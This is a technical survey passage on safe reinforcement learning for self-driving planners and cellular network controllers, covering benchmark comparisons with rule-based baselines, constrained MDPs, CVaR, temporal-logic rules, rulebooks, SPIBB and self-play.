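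Small errors can add up quickly in a planner trained to imitate human driving. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second, leaves the human path once in 1,000 decisions on average and never recovers. It then has a 14% chance of leaving the path within a 15-second scenario, and is almost certain to do so within half an hour. Real planners often recover, especially if developers add training examples that start from disturbed positions. Reinforcement learning deals with the problem more directly because the policy trains on the results of its own actions. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) give this as one of its advantages over imitation.

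### Rules against learning in 2025 and 2026

Jaeger and colleagues trained a policy with reinforcement learning on 500 million samples from *nuPlan*, and it scored within two points of PDM-Closed on Val14. GIGAFLOW, which learned by driving among copies of itself in simulation and used no *nuPlan* data, scored higher than PDM-Closed.

Val14 consists mostly of basic situations (*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, 2026). *interPlan*, an extension of *nuPlan*, has 80 unusual and highly interactive scenarios, including roadworks and crashed cars. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) gives results on both benchmarks for most of the planners below. The CaRL figure comes from *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026).

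| Planner | Method | Val14, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned from recorded driving | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned from recorded driving | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 90.6 | No figure |
| GIGAFLOW | Reinforcement learning | 93.8 | No figure |
| FlowDrive* | Learned, with a rule-based selection step | 93.0 | 44.1 |
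| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* combined | 94.2 | 54.1 |

On Val14, planners trained with reinforcement learning now match rule-based ones, while those trained only by imitation still score lower when the traffic reacts. On interPlan, PDM-Closed's score falls by more than half, but it still does better than both planners trained only on recordings. The best results come from combining rules with learning.

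On *interPlan*, PDM-Closed averaged 18 at roadworks, 9 when it had to overtake a parked vehicle and 0 when it met crashed cars, with a shared safety check replacing its own. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gave the planner perfect knowledge of where other vehicles would go, but the planner's score with replayed traffic rose only from 42.5 to 47.0. Inaccurate forecasts therefore explain little of its poor performance. A more likely cause is that all its proposals stay within a metre of the centreline, too close to get around a car blocking the lane.

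Other rule-based planners can outperform PDM-Closed. Look tested 16 textbook planners, including one that generates many smooth trajectories with different sideways offsets and end speeds and picks the collision-free one with the lowest penalty. That planner scored 79.3 on Test14-hard, a set of difficult *nuPlan* scenarios, against 75.2 for PDM-Closed and 69.2 for the purely learned Diffusion Planner. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PDM-Closed, because the Test14-hard scenarios were chosen by how badly PDM-Closed did in them.

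Look also tested whether rule-based planners can work without perfect information. UniAD is a learned model that turns camera images into a driving plan. Look kept its perception, replaced its planner with each of the 16 rule-based planners, and ran them in a simulator that renders realistic images. Nine scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. The best planner hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. It had no advantage when another car steered straight at it, because the forecasts did not include the turn. A newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, so the result is stronger evidence of a weakness in UniAD's planner than in learned planners in general.

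The *nuPlan* figures also depend on how the benchmark works. In its reactive mode, the other cars follow IDM and are unusually easy to predict. When *nuPlan-R* replaced them with learned traffic, the scores of PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid fell. On the other hand, *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) shows that parts of the score reward staying close to the human recording, which penalises planners that do not imitate it. Differences of one or two points on Val14 are therefore weak evidence that one planner is better, and even weaker evidence that it would be safer on a real road.

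### Expert rules for antenna tilt

In mobile networks, experts write rules that adjust each antenna based on its cell's past performance. The rule-based controller that Aumayr and colleagues used as their baseline proposes each change from a cell's coverage, capacity and quality indicators.

As an invented example, suppose each indicator is a risk between 0 and 1. A rule could tilt the beam up by one degree when the coverage risk is above 0.5 and the quality risk is below 0.3, tilt it down in the opposite case, and otherwise leave it unchanged. If coverage and quality are both poor, tilting up would improve coverage but probably worsen interference with neighbouring cells. The expert has to decide in advance which matters more, and the right choice may differ between a city centre and a valley.

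Aumayr and colleagues found in simulations that the rule-based controller started at a level of coverage and quality that experts considered safe, and stayed there with little fluctuation. However, they argue that such rules lack the scalability and adaptability that modern networks need.

A baseline can also be a trained model. Aumayr and colleagues used a neural network trained on records of past tilt changes as their second baseline.

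### The outer loop in link adaptation

Outer-loop link adaptation corrects for old or imprecise channel reports. The base station estimates the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio and adds a running correction, which rises by a small step after each acknowledged packet and falls by a larger step after each failed one. It then picks the fastest modulation and coding scheme that suits the corrected estimate.

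The operator sets a target error rate, which determines the ratio between the steps. If a fraction $p$ of packets fails, the correction stays level on average when the upward and downward movements cancel out:

$$(1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{up}} = p\,\Delta_{\text{down}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{\Delta_{\text{up}}}{\Delta_{\text{up}} + \Delta_{\text{down}}}$$

For a common target of 10%, the downward step must be nine times the upward one, for example 0.9 and 0.1 decibels. If fewer than 10% of packets fail, the correction rises and the base station uses faster schemes until failures become more frequent.

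The existing controller already works by trial and error on the live network, and its designers accept that one packet in ten will need to be resent.

The outer loop adjusts slowly. With the steps above, if the channel improves by five decibels, the correction needs 50 successful packets to catch up. A phone that sends short bursts of data may finish before then, and the channel of a fast-moving phone may have changed again. Demirel and colleagues cite both problems, along with the variety of phones in use, as reasons the method performs below the optimum. In their simulations, a policy trained with reinforcement learning delivered about 10% more data per cell than the existing method when phones always had data waiting, and about 20% more when phones moved fast.

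### Settings that engineers choose by hand

Many other network settings have no automatic controller. Saxena and Kovesdy (2026), in *Real-World Applications of AI in LTE and 5G-NR Network Infrastructure*, say that engineers choose transmit power, antenna direction and the thresholds for handing a call to another cell, and that operators often rely on periodic audits to find problems. The paper comes from Beamlink, which sells an automated alternative, but independent evidence also supports their account.

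*Cells on Autopilot* (Illian, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) studies the settings that determine which cell an idle phone connects to. The network broadcasts thresholds, and the phone applies them to the signal strengths it measures. Engineers usually choose these values from experience, refine them by trial and error and seldom change them as conditions vary.

When comparing cells of equal priority, a phone adds a margin to the signal strength of its current cell and subtracts an offset from that of each neighbour. The operator's settings for the Brazilian city of Petrópolis use a margin of 3 decibels and an offset of 14. A phone therefore switches only when a neighbour's signal is more than 17 decibels stronger, or about 50 times as powerful. An alternative configuration raised the offset to 20 decibels and the required difference to 23, or about 200 times the power. It also changed three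 other thresholds.

In the operator's data from 15 cells, the average download speed per phone differed by up to a factor of two between the two configurations. Load explains little of this, since the number of phones differed by only 9%. In simulation, the alternative was consistently slower, but in one large area it spread the traffic slightly more evenly, so an engineer who cared most about balancing traffic might have preferred it.

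Illian and colleagues then trained a policy to adjust six of these settings in a simulator built from real network data. It outperformed the conventional settings by up to 167%. They left the priorities between cells at the operator's values because changing them has large, abrupt effects.

### "Safe" as "accepted so far"

The main strength of rules is that engineers can read them. After a collision, an investigator can put the recorded speeds and distances into the RSS formula and check whether the car kept a safe distance. If a tilt rule causes trouble, its author can find the threshold responsible and change it. A neural network has no comparable formula, so engineers have to judge it mainly by its behaviour.

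A readable rule can still be wrong for new conditions. IDM and outer-loop link adaptation respond to every new measurement, but their settings and range of possible actions stay the same until someone changes them. For example, when a crashed car blocks the lane, PDM-Closed still evaluates the same 15 proposals.

Aumayr and colleagues call a controller safe if it does no worse than a baseline that people already accept. They note that a baseline may be safe in one part of a network but not in another. This definition makes safety measurable for developers, but it depends on who accepted the baseline and under what conditions.

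Defining safety as doing no worse than the baseline also carries over the baseline's faults. In the simulations by Vannella and colleagues, the worst-served cell performed worse under the rule-based controller than under a learner still in training. In Petrópolis, a learned controller that only matched the slower configuration could count as safe while giving some customers half the speed they might have had.

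When Le Large and colleagues tested the driving planner PDM-Closed on the 1,118 Val14 scenarios, it caused 25 collisions, though they judged about ten collisions in the benchmark to be unavoidable for any planner. A learned planner required only to do no worse than PDM-Closed could cause just as many. In the scenarios with crashed cars, any planner would meet that requirement, because PDM-Closed scores zero.

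## Writing the safety requirement as a constraint

Developers can require a learner to match the baseline. They can also name a harm, choose how to measure it and set a limit on it. A controller that exceeds the limit then fails the requirement, even in situations where the baseline exceeds it too.

### Reward, cost and limit

The usual way to write this down is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It extends the ordinary MDP with a cost function $C$, which scores harm separately from the reward, and a limit $d$. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within the limit:

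$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward and $J_C(\pi)$ the expected cost. If $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, then $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected value of $c_0+\gamma_c c_1+\gamma_c^2 c_2+\dots$, where $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for the cost. If there are several harms, each can have its own cost $C_i$ and limit $d_i$, as in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022).

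In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) model driving as a CMDP. The car earns one point per metre of progress, loses points for pointing the wrong way or straying from the lane centre, and earns another 10 for reaching its destination. It incurs a cost of 2 if it hits a vehicle or pedestrian, and the same cost if it leaves the road. Under a single limit on this cost, hitting a pedestrian and leaving the road count as equally bad, so a designer who disagrees needs different weights or separate limits.

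Policies trained with five existing safe reinforcement learning algorithms had average costs of 1.15 to 2.61 per scenario when tested on 1,000 scenarios from Waymo's recorded data. For one algorithm the average was 2.03 and the standard deviation 8.03, which suggests that a small share of the scenarios accounted for most of the cost.

Discounting makes the limit harder to interpret. If $\gamma_c$ is 0.99 and the car makes ten decisions a second, a crash 30 seconds into a trip counts about 5% as much as one at the start. The definition in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) allows a cost discount of 1, so that a crash counts the same whenever it happens.

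### Two networks with the same average

A policy can also meet a limit on expected cost and still cause an outage. Suppose a network carries the same number of calls every hour. Policy A drops 1% of them each hour. Policy B drops none for 99 hours and all of them in the hundredth. Both drop 1% on average, but under policy B nobody can call an ambulance for an hour.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates the two. It is the average cost over a stated worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

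$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0}^{\alpha}F^{-1}(1-u)\,du$$

where $F^{-1}(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of cases does not exceed. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the calculation uses the worst five hours in every hundred. Under A, each of those hours has 1% of calls dropped, so the CVaR is 1%. Under B, one hour has 100% dropped and the other four have none, so the CVaR is 20%.

A probability limit, or chance constraint, restricts how often something bad may happen. The table applies one to both policies, along with the other ways to write the requirement:

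| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| On average, at most 1% of calls dropped | Meets it | Meets it |
| Over the worst 5% of hours, at most 5% dropped on average | Meets it (1%) | Fails (20%) |
| More than 5% dropped in at most 2% of hours | Meets it (0% of hours) | Meets it (1% of hours) |
| At most 2% dropped in every hour | Meets it | Fails |
| On average, no worse than a baseline that drops 1.2% | Meets it | Meets it |

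Policy B meets the probability limit because that limit counts bad hours without regard to how bad they are. Tightening it to 0.5% of hours would rule B out.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) explains that risk-constrained versions of the CMDP replace the expected cost with a measure such as CVaR. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply CVaR to the reward instead. At junctions without traffic lights, their car picks the action whose worst predicted outcomes have the best average. They also describe CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or beyond a percentile, which works for smooth distributions but not for policy B. B's 95th percentile is zero dropped calls, so this definition would average all 100 hours and give 1%.

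CVaR adds little for very rare harms. If a crash is the only cost and happens on fewer than 5% of trips, the CVaR over the worst 5% is 20 times the expected cost, so limiting CVaR is the same as setting a stricter limit on the expected cost. CVaR is more useful for harms that vary in severity and are common enough to measure, such as poor coverage across a network's cells.

For collisions, a limit on the probability of having one during a trip is easier to interpret. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reports that such limits are hard to optimise directly and that most researchers rely on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation is to limit the expected number of unsafe time steps, which also limits the probability of ever being in an unsafe state because that probability cannot exceed the expected number. This may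 reject acceptable policies, because a car that leaves the road once and stays off it for 20 steps counts as 20 unsafe steps.

### Limits that hold at every step

The safe following distance in RSS has to hold at every moment, and a generous gap now cannot make up for a short one later. Wachi and colleagues write this kind of condition as

$$\Pr\left[C(s_t,a_t)\le d_t\right]=1\quad\text{for every } t$$

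The limit $d_t$ can change over time, as the speed limit does for a car moving along a road. According to *Saute RL* (2022), constraints that must hold with probability 1 are much stronger than constraints on averages or CVaR. Wachi and colleagues write that the reward is usually lower under these stronger constraints.

A controller can also turn a total budget into a limit on each step by tracking how much is left. Suppose an operator allows a cell 60 minutes of poor coverage a month. Once the cell has used 45 of them, the next tilt change must not risk more than 15. The remaining budget becomes part of the state, so the policy can learn to take fewer risks as the budget shrinks.

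Requiring a condition to hold with probability 1 makes sense only when the controller can ensure it. For example, the controller can maintain the gap to the vehicle ahead but not the gap to the vehicle behind.

### Requirements relative to a baseline

For antenna tilt, Vannella and colleagues wanted a guaranteed improvement over the existing controller. In its simplest form, this requires the expected reward of the new policy $\pi$ to be at least that of the baseline $\pi_b$.

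A policy can earn a higher total reward than the baseline while making one KPI worse. The Ericsson researchers' reward for tilt depends on the sum of the squared risks for coverage, capacity and quality. Suppose the baseline has a coverage risk of 0.3, a quality risk of 0.6 and no capacity risk, for a sum of 0.45. A new policy with a coverage risk of 0.6, a quality risk of 0.2 and no capacity risk has a sum of 0.40, so it earns a higher reward even though its coverage risk is twice as high. In *Safe RAN control*, Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021) therefore prefer to define safety separately from the reward. An operator could also compare each KPI with its baseline value.

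The forms suit different harms:

| Form of limit | Driving | Cellular network |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Frequent, minor harms such as harsh braking | Resent packets |
| CVaR | Severity of braking or delay on the worst trips | Coverage in the worst cells or hours |
| Probability of violation | A collision during a trip | A cell outage during a week |
| Every step | Following distance, speed limit | Permitted range of tilt angles |
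| No worse than the baseline | A minimum for each software update | Tilt changes where no absolute standard exists |

The form of the constraint also affects whether training itself can be safe. Wachi and colleagues found that algorithms for cumulative limits usually aim to satisfy them only once training has finished, whereas those for every-step limits typically try to satisfy them during training too. A developer who trains in a simulator needs only the finished policy to comply, but a controller that learns on live antennas must comply throughout training.

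### A limit or a penalty

Instead of setting a limit, a designer could multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward, but the weight is hard to choose. If Keswani and Bhattacharyya had used a weight of 1, the penalty for a crash would have equalled the reward for two metres of progress.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, contains no definition of safety that designers can turn into a reward, and that some designers set the collision penalty by hand. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. One of their checks compares the risk of crashing that a reward function makes worthwhile with the risk that people accept. Most of the reward functions failed this check.

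A limit has units, so an operator can check "at most 1% of calls dropped" against the network's own counters, and a regulator can write it into a licence. Neither can interpret a weight of 3 without the rest of the reward function. Raising the limit from 1% to 2% is also a visible decision. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that if a developer instead weakens a safety requirement by lowering its weight, the change will look like routine tuning.

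Finding a suitable weight can also take many training runs. In one of their examples, unrelated to driving or cellular networks, the task was to train a neural network with at least half of its parameters set to zero. It took seven complete runs, each with a different weight, to get close to that target without overshooting it.

A well-chosen penalty weight sometimes produces the same policy as a limit. Suppose an operator allows 1% of calls to drop and has three tilt policies to choose from. The cautious policy drops no calls. The middle policy drops 1% and delivers 4% more data than the cautious one, while the aggressive policy drops 4% and delivers 10% more data than the cautious one. The middle policy delivers the most data within the limit. It also scores highest if each 1% of extra data earns one point and each percentage point of dropped calls loses three. It then scores 4 − 3 = 1,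 compared with 0 for the cautious policy and 10 − 12 = −2 for the aggressive one. Any penalty weight between 2 and 4 gives the same choice.

Now suppose the middle policy delivers only 2% more data. It is still the best of the three within the limit, but no weight gives it the highest score. The aggressive policy scores highest at weights below 2.5, and the cautious one does at weights above 2.5.

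The reply therefore holds when each further increase in permitted harm brings a smaller gain than the last. Ramirez and colleagues prove more generally that a suitable weight exists if the problem is convex. The weight's value depends on the solution, so it is rarely known in advance. Training a neural network is rarely a convex problem.

In theory, choosing between policies at random can remove the gap. If the operator uses the aggressive policy a quarter of the time and the cautious one otherwise, the network drops 1% of calls on average and delivers 2.5% more data, which beats the middle policy. With a penalty weight of exactly 2.5, this mixture scores the same as either policy alone, so the penalty still doesn't favor the mixture. In the hours when the aggressive policy runs, 4% of calls also drop, which the operator may not accept.

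Penalties are still reasonable for preferences such as a smoother ride, and Ramirez and colleagues do not object to that use. They also acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a policy that satisfies a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data. Rare accidents are also no easier to measure with a constraint than with a penalty.

### Requirements in temporal logic

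Some requirements concern the order of events and are awkward to express as a sum of costs. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines true-or-false statements with operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until". *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left" as examples.

In the tool that Nikou and colleagues built for antenna tilt, a network engineer picks a formula, and software blocks tilt changes that are likely to break it. One of the formulas is

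$$(\Diamond\,\text{covHigh})\wedge(\Diamond\,\text{quaHigh})\wedge(\Diamond\,\neg\text{osHigh})$$

where the three labels stand for high coverage, high quality and high overshooting, meaning that the signal reaches too far. The paper translates it as "antenna never overshoots and will eventually achieve high coverage and high quality". But the last part of the formula requires only that overshooting is not high at some point. To rule it out altogether, that part would have to be □¬osHigh. Another formula in the paper has the opposite fault. According to its translation, three indicators must never be poor together, but the formula requires all three to be good all the time. Formal notation does not prevent such mistakes, though it does make them easy to find.

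Even with the correction, coverage could stay poor for a year and then recover, because "eventually" has no deadline. *TR2MTL* (2024), which uses language models to translate traffic rules, explains that LTL cannot express durations and that metric temporal logic can. The formula

$$\Box\,\Diamond_{[0,\,1\,\text{h}]}\,\text{covHigh}$$

means that at any moment, high coverage is never more than an hour away. An engineer still has to decide what counts as high.

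For traffic, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated German rules for dual carriageways into LTL. Each rule has a premise, which describes when it applies, and a conclusion, which describes what the car must do. The rule that a driver must not speed up while another car is overtaking becomes

$$\Box\left(\text{right}\wedge\text{near}\Rightarrow\neg\text{acc}\right)$$

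If the car is to the right of another vehicle and close to it, the car must not accelerate. Exceptions go into the rule's premise. For example, German law bans passing on the right but allows it in dense traffic, so the premise includes the condition that traffic is not dense.

The law leaves many thresholds unspecified. For this evaluation, Esterle and colleagues defined "near" as within three metres, "accelerate" as more than 0.5 m/s², and "dense" as at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres. They checked the rules against recordings of real drivers. In the German recordings, drivers were too close to the car in front about 8% of the time, and about one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. If the thresholds are right, a car that obeys every rule will drive more cautiously than the people around it and may struggle to merge.

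### When the rules conflict

Sometimes no action satisfies every rule. Esterle and colleagues found a contradiction in German law, which gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way but also requires drivers to let cars merge in turn where a lane ends. The law does not make one rule an exception to the other.

Cellular networks have similar conflicts. If an engineer chose a formula that the network could not satisfy, the tool built by Nikou and colleagues had no safe action to recommend, so they tried other formulas until one worked. This is risky because someone can weaken a safety requirement without deciding which part of it matters most.

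In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues rank the rules in advance. For each rule, a number measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. If the rules are in strict order, the planner compares trajectories on the most important rule first and uses the next one only to break ties. No situation is infeasible, because there is always a least bad trajectory. nuTonomy, the self-driving company where Censi, Slutsky and colleagues worked, used the method on its cars.

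Suppose the car cannot stop in time for an obstacle ahead. It can hit the obstacle or cross a double line into an empty lane. The rule against collisions ranks higher than the rule against crossing a double line, so the car crosses the line.

How a rule measures violations also matters. A speed-limit rule that records only "broken" or "not broken" gives a car no incentive to slow down once it has exceeded the limit. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring how long the car is over the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the body. Since kinetic energy is proportional to the square of the speed, braking from 50 to 35 km/h before an unavoidable impact roughly halves the energy the car carries.

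Two rules can also have equal rank or no ranking between them. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains the difference with a graph of six rules. In an example by Censi and colleagues, a car can stay in its lane and pass close to an obstacle, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. If clearance and lane-keeping are not ranked against each other, either choice is acceptable, and developers can rank them later without changing the rest.

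The same approach would work for a network. If a base station fails, its neighbours may be unable to cover the gap without interfering with one another. An operator who ranks emergency coverage above data speed has already decided to reduce speed first. A learner could handle such a ranking as a series of CMDPs, first minimising the cost for the top rule, then holding that cost at its minimum while minimising the cost for the next rule.

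A strict ranking has its own weakness, because the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. A car programmed to rank every reduction in collision risk above progress would stay parked. One solution is to treat any risk below a set limit as full compliance, but someone then has to choose the limit.

Someone also has to choose the order of the rules. Censi and colleagues show a rulebook that puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause. Under this rulebook, the car hits an object in its own lane rather than swerving into an oncoming vehicle. Applied strictly, the same order could make a car choose the more harmful of two collisions because someone else would be at fault. Censi and colleagues would ideally leave such priorities to national regulations based on public debate.

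## Learning from records and in simulation before going live

A learner that must keep harm below a limit still has to find out which actions cause harm. It can learn this from an existing controller's records or in a simulator, where exceeding the limit does no real harm. The risk then comes when the finished policy is deployed, because the records may have been sparse or the simulator inaccurate.

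### Changing the baseline only where there is enough data

Q-learning from records tends to overestimate, because it values each situation by the next action that looks best, and an action with few records can look best by luck. Suppose 1,000 options are equally good and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The option that looks best will seem about 16 points better than it is. Trying that option on a live system would correct the estimate, but a learner with only records can't try it.

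Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), a method that Laroche and colleagues published in 2019, deals with this by falling back on the baseline wherever the data are thin. Vannella and colleagues, at Ericsson and the Swedish university KTH, applied it to antenna tilt:

1. Let the baseline run the network, and record the state, action, reward and next state at each decision.
2. Count how often each action occurs in each state.
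3. Mark a state-action pair as rare if its count is below a threshold, $N_\wedge$.
4. For rare pairs, keep the probability with which the baseline takes that action.
5. Give the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action has the highest estimated value.
6. Train a Q-network on the assumption that the controller will follow this mixed policy from the next state onwards.

If $\mathfrak{B}$ is the set of rare pairs and $\pi_b$ the baseline, the Q-network's training target for a recorded step is

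$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a':(s',a')\in\mathfrak{B}} \pi_b(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a') + \gamma \left(\sum_{a':(s',a')\notin\mathfrak{B}} \pi_b(a'\mid s')\right) \max_{a':(s',a')\notin\mathfrak{B}} Q(s',a')$$

As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 30 and the records for the next state look like this:

| Action | Baseline's probability | Records | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the antenna alone | 80% | 240 | −1.4 |
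| Tilt up | 15% | 45 | −1.0 |
| Tilt down | 5% | 15 | −0.2 |

Tilting down has the highest estimated value, −0.2, but that estimate is based on only 15 records. SPIBB therefore keeps the probability of tilting down at 5% and gives the other 95% to tilting up, so the next state is worth 0.05 × (−0.2) + 0.95 × (−1.0) = −0.96. With a reward of −0.3 and the study's discount factor of 0.9, the target is about −1.16. Ordinary Q-learning would value the next state at −0.2, which gives a target of −0.48.

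If the threshold is very high, every pair counts as rare and the method reproduces the baseline. At a threshold of zero, the method becomes ordinary Q-learning, with no protection.

The method also needs a baseline that varies its actions. If the existing rules never tilted the antenna down in a certain kind of state, the new policy will not either, even if it would help. Strictly deterministic rules provide little to learn from, except where they produced different actions in similar states.

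Counting the records of each state-action pair is hard because a cell's state consists of four continuous numbers, so two records almost never match exactly. Dividing each number into ten ranges would give 10,000 states and 30,000 state-action pairs, and ten records of each pair would require 300,000 records. Vannella and colleagues instead used a pseudo-count, which is meant to take records of similar states into account.

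### What SPIBB achieved on 21 simulated cells

The simulated network had 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 phones. Vannella and colleagues tried SPIBB with two baselines, the rule-based controller and the deep Q-network they had stopped halfway through training. The results below are averages over 20 runs, with 100 records for training, or about five decisions per cell. Rewards closer to zero are better.

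| Controller | Average reward | Average over the worst 5% of runs | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −0.562 | −0.649 | −0.681 |
| Half-trained network | −0.327 | −0.448 | −0.527 |
| SPIBB from the half-trained network | −0.278 | −0.399 | −0.486 |
| Rules | −0.219 | −0.309 | −0.626 |
| SPIBB from the rules | −0.151 | −0.224 | −0.295 (printed as 0.295) |
| Best policy found | −0.141 | −0.211 | −0.295 |

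Starting from the rules, SPIBB closed 87% of the gap to the best policy found. This improvement is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Starting from the half-trained network, SPIBB closed only 26% of the gap and ended up worse than the rules. A policy can therefore improve on its baseline and still be a poor choice to deploy.

SPIBB also seems to have improved on the rules' poor result in the cell where they did worst. This assumes that its printed score of 0.295 is missing a minus sign, which is almost certainly the case because the reward cannot be positive and the best policy found scored −0.295.

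The paper has other inconsistencies. The text gives a threshold of 10 for the 87.2% gain, but that figure matches the table labelled with a threshold of 100. With only 100 records, a threshold of 100 would make practically every pair rare, and SPIBB should then have copied the rules, so the label is probably wrong. The printed reward formula also lacks the minus sign needed to produce negative rewards. The printed pseudo-count adds up distances between states, so a state unlike any in the records would get a higher count than a familiar one, when the method needs it to get a lower one.

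Even with 100 records, SPIBB beat the half-trained network at every threshold, including 300. No state-action pair could have appeared 300 times in 100 records, so SPIBB should have reproduced the network exactly. This discrepancy affects how far the safety claim can be trusted. The improvement may come from how the trained policy picks its actions. According to the paper, it picks them at random, with higher probabilities for actions with higher Q-values. The description includes no step that keeps rare actions at the baseline's probabilities. If that description is complete, SPIBB's constraint affected the training targets but did not restrict the finished controller.

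The average improvement is still encouraging, and 50 records were enough to beat either baseline. But when the rules were the baseline, the results were very sensitive to the threshold, especially for the worst cell, so an operator could not choose a safe threshold from this study alone. The records also came from the same static simulation as the tests, with phones spread evenly over the area. In a real network, the records come from past traffic, and the policy has to handle future traffic.

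### Adding rewards to human driving records

Counting is less promising for driving because describing a traffic scene takes far more than four numbers. Records of good drivers also contain few near-crashes, the situations a planner most needs to learn about.

At Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used records for ordinary driving and simulated trial and error for the rest. Their policy maximises

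$$J(\pi)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

The first term, $J(\pi)$, is the expected discounted reward that the policy earns in simulation. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is higher when the policy gives a high probability to the $N$ recorded human actions $a_i$. Both terms guide the policy in situations that the records cover, but only the reward guides it in other situations.

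The reward covers only safety. It is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other objects and at least a metre inside the edge of the road. A car that passes 40 centimetres from a parked van scores −0.6, so the policy receives a penalty before the car hits anything. In tests, this worked better than a reward that changed only when the car hit something or left the road.

The records came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second clips. A separate model estimated how likely each clip was to end in a collision or near miss when Waymo's planner drove it in simulation. Training on the hardest tenth of the clips gave the best results. A failure below means that the car hit something or left the road:

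| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of clips | Failures, all clips | Progress compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed-loop simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combined method had 38% fewer failures than the better of the two imitation methods on the hardest clips, but no such advantage across all clips. It also covered less ground than the human drivers, so some of the safety gain may come from hesitating more. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without much effect on safety, while a large one made the driving worse.

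The study by Lu and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, because the other road users in its simulator followed their recordings and could not react. Of the 40 combined-policy failures that the team sorted by cause, 15 involved another road user running into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been in the recording. A real driver might have braked. A policy trained this way may learn to avoid slowing down even where slowing down is safe.

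### Learning among copies of itself

Self-play gets around this by letting the learner drive every car in the simulation. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic improves along with the policy, so the situations get harder without anyone designing them. Self-play also needs no records of human driving.

The best-known example is GIGAFLOW (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025), which scored higher than PDM-Closed on Val14. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), its developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road. For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that human drivers have one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

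The simulated figure does not show that GIGAFLOW drives more safely than a person, because its cars met only copies of themselves and drove on synthetic maps. *TerraZero* points out that the cars also all shared the same dynamics. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce the approach with open-source software, with the long-term aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting policies did not reach GIGAFLOW's performance. The team had changed the training process, so this was not a strict replication, but it suggests that the result is hard to obtain.

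Driving among copies also differs from driving among people. Most successes of self-play come from games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and a strategy that holds up against a perfect opponent also holds up against a weak one. Road users, however, have to coordinate, and copies of one policy can settle on habits that work only among themselves. For example, they might all pull out into gaps so small that a human driver would not expect it. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It adds a reward for driving that is likely under a model of human behaviour. This keeps the policy closer to human habits but makes training depend partly on records again.

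Simulation also differs from real driving in what the car can see. Self-play needs billions of steps, so the simulators leave out cameras and give each car an exact list of the objects and lanes around it. *Pictura* (2026) notes that few if any on-board sensors can supply this information.

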